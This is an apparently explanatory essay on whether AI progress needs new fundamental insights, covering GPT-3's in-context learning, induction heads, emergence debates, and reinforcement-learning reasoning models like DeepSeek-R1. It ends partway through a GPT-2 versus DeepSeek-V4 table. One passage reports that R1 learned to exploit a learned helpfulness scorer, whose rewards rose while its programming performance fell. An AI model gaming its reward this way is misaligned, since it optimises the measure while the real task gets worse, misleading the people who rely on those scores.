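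In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system to be symbolic. Four months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Respondents could still hold their view, since contest mathematics is only one kind of reasoning, but it is one where formal symbolic methods should have had an advantage. Marcus, however, argues that recent models that write and run code while they reason are hybrids of the kind he has long recommended.

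The same AAAI report says that five years earlier most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with plain-English statements, such as an instruction to prefer the answer that sounds most like Martin Luther King or Gandhi. The remark describes surprise at a method, but it is a recollection, and the report cites no survey from 2020 to support it.

In all the recorded cases, someone expected a familiar method to fail and it did better than they thought. These surprises would pass the surprise test, but they count against the need for a new insight. Each refutes only a particular doubt. AI Impacts catalogued such doubts in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* and notes that some may be special cases of more general ones. A model can therefore overcome a specific failure while the general problem behind it remains.

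The opposite kind of surprise, at a method nobody had thought of, hardly appears in the records, because a forecaster can't assign a probability to an idea that no one has had yet, except as part of "something else". Few forecasts in 2016 could have named the transformer. People can, however, say how large the missing idea would have to be. In *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017), written four months before the transformer paper, the mathematician Sarah Constantin predicted that human-level AI within a hundred years would need a conceptual breakthrough. She counted neural networks and backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's parameters, as major advances, and LSTMs and convolutional networks as minor ones.

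On that scale the transformer would be a minor advance, since it is another type of network. If systems built on it reach what Constantin meant by strong AI without a larger advance, her prediction will have failed, and nobody will have to argue about what she would have counted. Forecasting tournaments could settle the matter as clearly by asking whether the first system to pass some test will rely on a method already published when the forecast was made. The closest thing at present is a public wager on whether transformers will still lead in language processing at the start of 2027.

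## In-context learning in GPT-3: a new capability from an old method

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is a well-documented case of a familiar method doing more than most researchers expected. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a few worked examples of a task into the model's prompt without changing its parameters. The model could then often do the task, such as translating a sentence or adding two numbers, an ability called in-context learning. Previously, developers who wanted a language model to do a new task well usually had to fine-tune it by training it further on thousands of labelled examples.

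### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI had announced GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in February 2019. The main difference between the two was size.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
| Longest input | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Training compute (1 petaflop/s-day is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) | Tens of petaflop/s-days | Several thousand petaflop/s-days |
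| Attention | Every layer covers all earlier tokens | Every other layer covers only nearby tokens |

Both models learned by predicting the next token. The change to attention came from a design that OpenAI researchers published in 2019 to save computation on long inputs, so it is unlikely to have produced new abilities.

The data changed too. GPT-2's text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while for GPT-3 OpenAI filtered a huge crawl of the web and added books and Wikipedia. We can separate the effect of size from the effect of data because Brown's group also trained seven smaller versions, with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, on the same amount of the same mixture. For another two orders of magnitude of compute, the loss kept following the power law that Kaplan's group had found, with at most a slight departure.

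### Prompts with no, one or many examples

Brown's group tested the models with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction, such as "Translate English to French", and the text to translate, but no examples. A one-shot prompt adds a single example, and a few-shot prompt includes as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. The model then continues the text. If the prompt lists English words beside their French equivalents and ends with "cheese", the most likely continuation is "fromage".

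The table gives the percentage of correct answers with few-shot prompts. In the symbol task, the model removes stray characters from a word, for example turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Removing symbols | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| 350 million | 4.1 | 0.3 | 16.3 |
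| 760 million | 3.5 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 4.2 | 32.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 6.6 | 42.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 11.0 | 51.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

Trivia scores rise steadily, as we would expect if larger models simply store more facts. Addition scores stay below 12% for the six smallest models, then rise to 55.5% when the number of parameters doubles from 6.7 to 13 billion.

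Examples helped most on the symbol task. With only an instruction, the largest model got 77% of the two-digit sums and 64% of the trivia questions right, but it restored only 8% of the words. Web pages are unlikely to contain many such exercises, so the model was probably learning the task from the prompt. In general, though, Brown and colleagues couldn't tell how often GPT-3 learns a task from the examples and how often it uses them to recognise a task from its training. They thought translation must be a case of recognition.

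OpenAI's researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised its sums. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which they took as a sign that it was calculating. A commenter in the forum thread *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* objected that a model would make the same mistake if it had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column. But that model would get many two-digit sums wrong, and GPT-3 got all the two-digit sums in the test right.

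GPT-3 still failed at some tasks that people find easy. It could almost never reverse the letters of a word. It also did little better than guessing on Word in Context (WiC), which requires deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

### How new the ability was

Radford, Wu and colleagues had already published the idea behind GPT-3's prompts in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, they argued that the web is full of unintended demonstrations of tasks. For example, an article that quotes a French phrase and explains it in English demonstrates translation, so a model that predicts such articles well enough has to learn something about translating.

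GPT-2 gave this idea some weak support. When researchers added "TL;DR:" after a news article, GPT-2 wrote summaries that scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random. The score fell by 6.4 points without this prompt, so the prompt had some effect. For translation and question answering, the researchers put example pairs into the prompt, a method later called few-shot prompting. GPT-2 correctly answered 4.1% of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset, and GPT-3 later answered 29.9%. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2's abilities on such tasks as "rudimentary".

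Networks that learn without changing their parameters are older still. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and two colleagues trained an LSTM on many small learning problems. It could then learn a new one from a series of examples by changing only its activations, the temporary numbers a network calculates as it processes input. Brown's group cites this work as one of the closest precedents. But Hochreiter's group had to design the training problems, whereas GPT-3 learned the ability from ordinary text.

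GPT-2 could do several of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper, but poorly. GPT-3 sometimes matched systems that developers had fine-tuned for the task, which made in-context learning look like a new capability. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the behaviour as surprising and "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

### Induction heads

Nobody had built in-context learning into GPT-3, so researchers had to work out afterwards how transformers do it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes induction heads as part of the answer. Induction heads are attention heads (the parallel attention calculations inside each layer of a transformer) that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

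Suppose a story mentions "Orla Venn", and "Orla" appears again a page later. If each name is one token, the calculation goes as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, a different head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Venn" now holds a record that "Orla" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the second "Orla" produces a query that matches any position with "Orla" recorded as the previous token. The match is "Venn".
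3. The induction head copies "Venn" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The procedure works for any two tokens, even random ones that never occurred together in training. It needs at least two layers, because the later head uses the earlier head's output. Olsson's group suggested that large models also have looser versions, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones. These could help with few-shot prompts, where each example follows the same pattern.

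To test this, they followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved suddenly early in training. Induction heads formed at the same time, and the loss curve showed a bump. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the in-context learning.

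The evidence for small models is strong because it comes from intervening on the heads directly. For large models it is mostly correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. The evidence also concerns how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, which is different from few-shot accuracy. A model may predict the 500th token of a novel better simply because the characters' names have already appeared.

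Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested few-shot learning more directly in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling different heads in 12 language models. Few-shot performance, especially in larger models, depended mainly on function vector heads, which encode the task that the examples illustrate. Many of these heads had begun as induction heads, so induction may be a step toward a more complex mechanism.

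Induction heads still matter a lot in some models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports what happened when they were removed from three models predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supports the basic account, since the induction heads it examines attend to tokens because of earlier patterns in the text, not because of the kind of token.

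Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did a theoretical study of a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They found that the training time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length.

This explains little of the gap between GPT-3 and its smaller versions. Induction heads form early in the training of any transformer with more than one layer, so the smaller versions should have had them too.

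### Whether abilities appear abruptly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases like GPT-3's sudden improvement at addition. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extending the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs did no better than guessing on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs did much better. Some techniques were emergent too, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning, which began to help only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOPs.

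In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that they found mostly smooth improvement when they replotted the results using continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

Scoring can create a jump. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right independently with probability p, and the test gives credit only if every step is right. The model then succeeds with probability p²⁰.

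| Accuracy on each step | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the whole task | 1.2% | 3.9% | 12.2% | 35.8% | 66.8% |

Accuracy on each step rises smoothly by 18 points, while success on the whole task rises almost sixtyfold. On a test of 50 problems, the model with 80% accuracy will more often than not solve none, so a plot would show a score of zero and then a sudden jump. People who need a correct answer care about success on the whole task, but accuracy on each step is a better guide to how the next model will perform.

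Wei's group had anticipated this argument and thought it only partly right. On six tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only has to choose between a few answers, with no long chain of steps to get right.

The scoring argument also seems incomplete for GPT-3's addition results. If we treat the answer to a two-digit sum as three equally difficult digits, a score of 11.9% implies about 49% accuracy on each digit, and a score of 55.5% implies about 82%. That is still a big improvement for a model with twice as many parameters. The calculation is rough, because a single GPT-3 token often covers several digits.

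Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended emergence more strongly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, which compared performance with pretraining loss instead of model size. On certain tasks, models acquired the ability only when their loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous measures. Models of different sizes performed equally well if they had the same loss and the same kind of training data and architecture. A small model trained on more text might therefore cross the same threshold as a large one.

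*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, however researchers score it. We don't know how many ordinary tasks have a limit like this. The dispute continues partly because people disagree about what a score means. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that scores have to be compared with a baseline for the task. A model whose scores follow a smooth curve but stay at the level of guessing still can't do the task.

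The dispute matters less for identifying fundamental insights than it first appears. If Schaeffer's group is right, there was often no break in the trend, and if Wei's group is right, more compute caused the breaks.

### Opposite verdicts from two tests

GPT-3 fails the method test because its architecture and training objective were nearly the same as GPT-2's, and few-shot prompting had already appeared in the GPT-2 paper.

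In-context learning in GPT-3 mostly passes the surprise test. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that doubling a model's size had improved the leading score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the best score by 8 points with no examples in its prompt and by 18 points with examples.

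Some people were less surprised. The GPT-3 paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would keep improving. In March 2019, the forum commenter who wrote the postmortem correctly predicted that GPT-3 would appear in 2020 with 100 billion to a trillion parameters. The commenter was less accurate about its abilities, expecting it to handle pictures and not mentioning that it might learn new tasks from examples.

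GPT-3's designers underestimated what their method could do with more scale alone. The model did no better than chance on WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The designers suggested that it might have failed because it reads text in only one direction, or because of its training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. In 2022 Google's PaLM, which also reads in one direction, did better than chance on WiC with 540 billion parameters. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, which used about as much compute as GPT-3, did not.

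### Whether the insight was that scale is enough

One could argue that GPT-3 did involve a fundamental insight, that scale is enough, and this is partly right. Developers no longer had to collect a dataset for every task, and Olsson's group writes that this changed the basic economics of training models. Researchers also learned that predicting varied text can produce a general ability to pick up new tasks. That is a claim about learning, so it might pass a loose version of the concept test.

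But "enough" is too strong. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction would probably reach its limits, and suggested adding reinforcement learning, human feedback and images. The rest of the claim wasn't new. Radford's group had proposed in 2019 that a large enough text predictor would learn tasks from the web, and the scaling hypothesis makes a much broader claim of the same kind. GPT-3 was strong evidence for an idea some people already held, but its designers couldn't explain how few-shot learning worked.

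A useful check is whether somebody could have built the system without having the idea. Nobody could have built a transformer without thinking of replacing recurrence with attention. But a company that trained GPT-3 only to get a better text predictor would have ended up with a model that could learn from examples in its prompt, even if nobody expected it. The belief in scale mattered because it persuaded OpenAI to pay for the experiment.

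If discoveries of this kind count as fundamental insights, the claim that AGI needs one loses most of its content, because the missing insight could simply be that a much larger version of an existing system works. Sutton, who thinks language models are a dead end, would say he meant something else, while someone who expects AGI to be prosaic could agree that such a discovery is still to come.

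## Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute as new things to scale

Reinforcement learning was one of the additions that GPT-3's designers suggested in 2020. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning to improve the long chain of reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 papers of the AIME, a 15-question exam that helps select contestants for the US Mathematical Olympiad. With one attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74% and the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI did not publish its training method, but four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published one that worked about as well.

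### How a reasoning model learns

The method is trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had gone through pretraining only. They turned it into a model called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model receives 32 questions and writes 16 solutions to each, with the reasoning first and the answer last.
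2. A program scores every solution. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs code on test cases, and it also rewards the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the same question.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, gives solution i the score

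A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right solution then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO also limits how far one step can change the model and penalises it for drifting from a recent version of itself.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem gets at least one right answer in 16 attempts only 15% of the time. So the method needs a pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally.

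DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million solutions. Its score on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark from about 55% to 90%. Without being shown how to reason, it wrote longer solutions and used words such as "mistake" and "verify" five to seven times as often. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution at step 8,200, which may partly explain this change.

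R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek made the released model, R1, in stages that alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for a later version of o1. The training beyond DeepSeek-V3-Base took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's share of this equalled only 3.75% of the compute for pretraining.

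The method is weaker where no program can check the answer, as with essays. DeepSeek trained a second model to score how helpful an answer was, and found that R1 could learn to exploit it. In one run, the rewards from this second model kept rising while R1's performance on programming contests fell. For tasks whose answers a program can't check, DeepSeek relied on human examples and used only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

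### Two more ways to spend compute

Developers of reasoning models can scale reinforcement learning and inference-time compute as well as pretraining. They can use more compute in reinforcement learning for more problems, attempts and training steps, and more at inference time for longer reasoning or more attempts when somebody uses the model.

Longer reasoning helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of calculation it can do before it produces a token. Each token of reasoning gives it another pass through the layers, with its earlier conclusions available as input. The model can therefore do more calculation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

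Extra attempts help in a simpler way. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

although somebody still has to pick out the right one. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% by using a trained scoring function to choose among 1,000.

Reinforcement learning does more than teach a model to write longer. *T1* (2025) describes an experiment that cut off a model's reasoning at chosen lengths and then asked for the answer. At the same cutoff, the model kept improving on the AIME as its reinforcement learning continued.

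### Search in games and step-by-step prompts

Game-playing programs combined learning with search years earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves, then improved by playing against itself. During a game, it explored many possible continuations before each move. Its successor AlphaZero learned without imitating human moves. In 2021 Andy Jones measured the tradeoff between training compute and search compute in AlphaZero-style programs that played the board game Hex. A tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search compute.

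In 2022 researchers found a simple way for language models to use more compute at run time. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which puts worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt. Others found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could work without examples. In August 2024, a month before o1, Charlie Snell and colleagues reported that a small model could outperform one about 14 times larger if it used extra run-time compute well. This held for mathematics problems that the small model already had a reasonable chance of solving, but the extra compute helped little on the hardest ones.

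Developers had also been using reinforcement learning on language models for years, mostly to make their answers suit people's preferences. GRPO, which DeepSeek published in early 2024, simplified an algorithm from 2017. So the main pieces were public before o1. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that chain-of-thought prompting and similar methods search for a good solution without changing the model, whereas reinforcement learning uses the results of the search to change the model's parameters.

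Language models still can't learn from scratch through reinforcement learning as AlphaZero did. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that an untrained model has so many possible outputs that it would almost never earn a reward. Reinforcement learning therefore builds on pretraining rather than replacing it.

### How performance grows along the new axes

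OpenAI's announcement charted o1's AIME accuracy against reinforcement-learning compute and, separately, against inference-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both charts. The compute axes were logarithmic but had no numbers.

Khatri's group, most of whom worked at Meta, looked for a formula that would make such gains predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on training runs and fitted an S-shaped curve:

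R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of problems solved after C units of reinforcement-learning compute, R₀ is the starting level and A is the ceiling. The model makes half its possible gain by C_mid, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, it makes three quarters of that gain by 3 × C_mid and nine tenths by 9 × C_mid.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run accurately predicted the results up to 100,000. That is a much easier test than OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, because the compute only doubled. Khatri and colleagues also found that many popular refinements change how fast a model approaches its ceiling but barely move the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer at 32-bit precision, however, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

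### What each gain costs

In October 2025 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used the slopes of OpenAI's charts to estimate how much compute these gains require. He found that 100 times more inference-time compute typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80% on tests like the AIME. The slope for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take 10,000 times more compute. The table gives his rough equivalents.

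| Gain | Increase in reinforcement-learning compute | Increase in inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| About the step from o1 to o3 | 10× | 3× |
| From 20% to 80% on the AIME | 10,000× | 100× |
| Equal to 100× more pretraining, about one GPT generation | 1,000,000× | 1,000× |

Early increases in reinforcement learning compute were cheap because developers started from so little. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, the total training bill rises by only about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord thought xAI's Grok 4 had reached equal compute by July 2025. He concluded that cheap gains from scaling reinforcement learning were nearly over and that developers would have to rely more on inference-time compute, which they pay for every time someone uses the model.

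The last row of the table is the least certain, because Ord combined several rough estimates to get it. With Jones's ratio for Hex, 100 times more training would be worth about 225 times more inference, and the million would fall to about 50,000. Ord's calculation also assumes fixed methods, but developers kept improving them. Scores on FrontierMath kept climbing quickly in 2026, so even if he was right about the slope, it was a poor guide to how fast models would improve.

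In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH and a mock version of the AIME. This agrees fairly well with Ord's estimate. In one early case he examined, reinforcement learning let a model use reasoning about 30 times longer, which by his conversion rate equals about a tenfold increase in pretraining.

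Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and only "every once in a while" 10×. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarizes Ho and Berg's result as showing that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. That fits the historical estimate from Ho's group, but the estimate from Gundlach's group at 2023 scale was about 50 times larger. Ho and Berg's figure also leaves out the extra cost of running o1 and comes from subjects that suit reasoning models. OpenAI reported that people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o on some language tasks.

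### Measurements from 2026

Shen's group studied how the old and new axes interact, using chess because a program can verify every move. They pretrained transformers with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. Over the range they tested, the results fitted

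R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log₁₀(C / C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref a fixed reference level. Each tenfold increase in C adds the same amount, g, and g is larger for models that read more games in pretraining. A model with a lower pretraining loss also did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained a language model with a billion parameters on mathematics.

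The best share of the training budget for reinforcement learning grew with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those. But the result suggests that companies should scale pretraining and reinforcement learning together, since a weak pretrained model gains little from reinforcement learning.

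Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether fitted curves still predict well when training continues for nearly twice the compute used in the fit. The curves predicted well in mathematics, which dominated the training, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri's group had tested its predictions on problems from the same set as the training problems, which makes prediction easier.

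In April 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* named pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time reasoning as the three axes along which the company scales its models. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of reinforcement-learning steps, including on problems the model had not seen in training. Meta also penalised the model for long reasoning. On some tests, including the AIME, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its solutions again. If other developers can do the same, reinforcement learning may also reduce the compute needed for each answer, which a plot of accuracy alone would not show.

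### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

For the concept test, it matters whether reinforcement learning creates new ways of reasoning or makes existing ones more reliable. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent argument for the second view. Reinforcement-learning models do better than their pretrained versions when each gets a few attempts, but the pretrained versions often catch up when both get many. On this view, pretraining already makes the right solutions possible, and reinforcement learning mostly makes rare successes dependable.

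That could still be a large change in practice. A model that solves a problem 0.5% of the time has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts, but nobody would rely on its first answer. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 70%, the model becomes useful, even though it could already solve the problem occasionally.

Cheng's group compared the strategies a model used before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across 16 solutions to each of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the solutions written after training used a strategy that appeared in none of the model's 16 earlier solutions to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 solutions from before training compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of those from after training used binary search, which is much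 faster on long inputs.

This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model, since a strategy that it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 51% of the problems on the planning test BoxNet, up from 34% before training, but the number of mathematics problems solved mostly fell. Cheng and colleagues showed mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can produce both patterns.

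In chess, where the researchers could calculate the probability of every move, the effect of reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the puzzle. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On harder ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

The dispute over whether reinforcement learning discovers solutions or only amplifies what is already in the model has no clean resolution, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Strictly speaking, no solution is ever absent. The two sides may disagree mainly about how rare a solution must be before finding it counts as discovery.

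### What four of the tests imply

Reasoning models pass part of the method test. R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3-Base but a different training objective. However, AlphaGo used that kind of objective in 2016, and Khatri's group describes its own best recipe as a combination of existing methods. The result depends on whether the objective must be new to AI or only new as a way of teaching language models to reason. Arthur's definition of a radical invention fits the second reading better.

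The advance mostly fails the concept test. Researchers learned that pretrained models could solve many more problems than their ordinary answers suggested, and that checkable problems and enough compute would bring this ability out. This is a discovery about learning, comparable to the finding that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its prompt, but it doesn't explain what reasoning is. Part of the ability may have come from the pretraining data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, and on some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

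The surprise test should be applied separately to the result and the method. The result surprised Chollet, and probably other sceptics at least as much. Insiders had less reason to be surprised by the method, because many laboratories had been pursuing the idea, though its details can still be unexpected. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with some of o1's developers, introduces the combination of language models and AlphaGo-style learning as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Sequoia Capital also says that o1's approaches to problems sometimes surprised OpenAI's own researchers.

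Reasoning models clearly break the trend if we plot test scores against pretraining compute. R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold after extra training that cost less than 4% as much as pretraining. Capability indices also started to rise faster in 2024. But accuracy rises smoothly with both reinforcement-learning and inference-time compute, so much of the apparent break comes from leaving those two axes off the plot. The break shrinks further if we also count the price of running the models.

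### New paradigm, patch or more of the same

Khatri and colleagues write that scaling reinforcement learning is "emerging as a critical paradigm", and the podcast notes for Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026) say that OpenAI's reasoning technology "ushered in a new era for the entire AI field". These descriptions are fair in practice, since developers now spend their compute differently and expect different things from a model. But they are claims about importance, and a change can be important without introducing a new idea about intelligence.

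Another view is that the models themselves have become a different kind of system. Chollet came close to this when he described o3 as a system that searches for solutions. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, disagrees. He says the models have the same architecture and "the same next token target", and he accuses former sceptics of lying when they claim that chain of thought changed the nature of language models. He thinks such models might reach AGI without a fundamentally new paradigm.

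He is right about the architecture, and a reasoning model does write one token at a time. But next-token prediction is the training target only in pretraining, and Sanfilippo himself credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to choose tokens that lead to a useful answer. A sceptic could honestly have thought that imitating text would never be enough, then changed their mind when developers started training models on results.

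Jerry Tworek, who helped lead OpenAI's work on reasoning models and left in January 2026, is a notable dissenter. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of a podcast from later that month, reports that he still calls the arrival of reasoning models "tectonic". In August the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 described a newer interview in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) ("After leaving OpenAI and Google, two leaders of large-model work decide to compete on the next architecture"). Tworek had believed large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025.

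Tworek changed his mind because gains in the laboratory didn't fully carry over to everyday use. Developers design training tasks around the abilities they want and then test the model on similar tasks, so the scores rise. Users bring vaguer problems, in combinations nobody prepared for. When a model fails at something new, staff collect examples and retrain it. Tworek concludes that the staff are doing the learning, rather than the model. He says in-context learning doesn't solve this, because the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends or the text grows too long. Continually updating the parameters takes a lot of data and can destroy older abilities.

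Tworek now runs the company Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. They want an architecture with a built-in way of learning from experience. Anil regards long written reasoning as a workaround for the transformer's limited depth, since the model has to write more tokens to get more steps of calculation. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* reports that the company is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning.

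Tworek's view deserves weight because he had access to results that outsiders don't see, and because he first expected reinforcement learning to be enough and then decided it wasn't. Most recorded surprises about methods involve sceptics who expected too little. But he has a commercial reason to say that the large laboratories are missing something. Companies could also reply that longer contexts and frequent retraining will be good enough for most work.

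Even if he is right, people may not agree that the missing piece is a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues classify models that keep learning after release as an evolution of the current paradigm. Core Automation doesn't insist on abandoning the transformer completely, so its system could be a modified transformer that learns in a new way.

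## Many small changes to the language model and whether it is still the same kind of system

If Tworek and Anil add continual learning to a modified transformer, they will extend a long list of changes that developers have made to language models. Few of those changes would pass any of the five tests on their own, but together they have replaced most of the parts that GPT-2 had in 2019. If enough small changes can turn one kind of system into another, AI could reach a new paradigm without a fundamental new insight.

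### GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4 part by part

Most leading companies keep their designs secret, but DeepSeek described its open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The table compares the larger version, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the largest GPT-2.

| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Main effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | A learned list of numbers for each of 1,024 positions | Rotation of part of each query and key | Attention responds to the distance between tokens |
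| Normalization | Subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation | Divides by the root mean square | Less computation |
| Activation | GELU, a smooth curve | SwiGLU, with caps on extreme values | Part of each layer controls how much of the rest passes through |
| Attention | Each token reads all earlier tokens | Each token reads compressed or selected entries | Long inputs become affordable |
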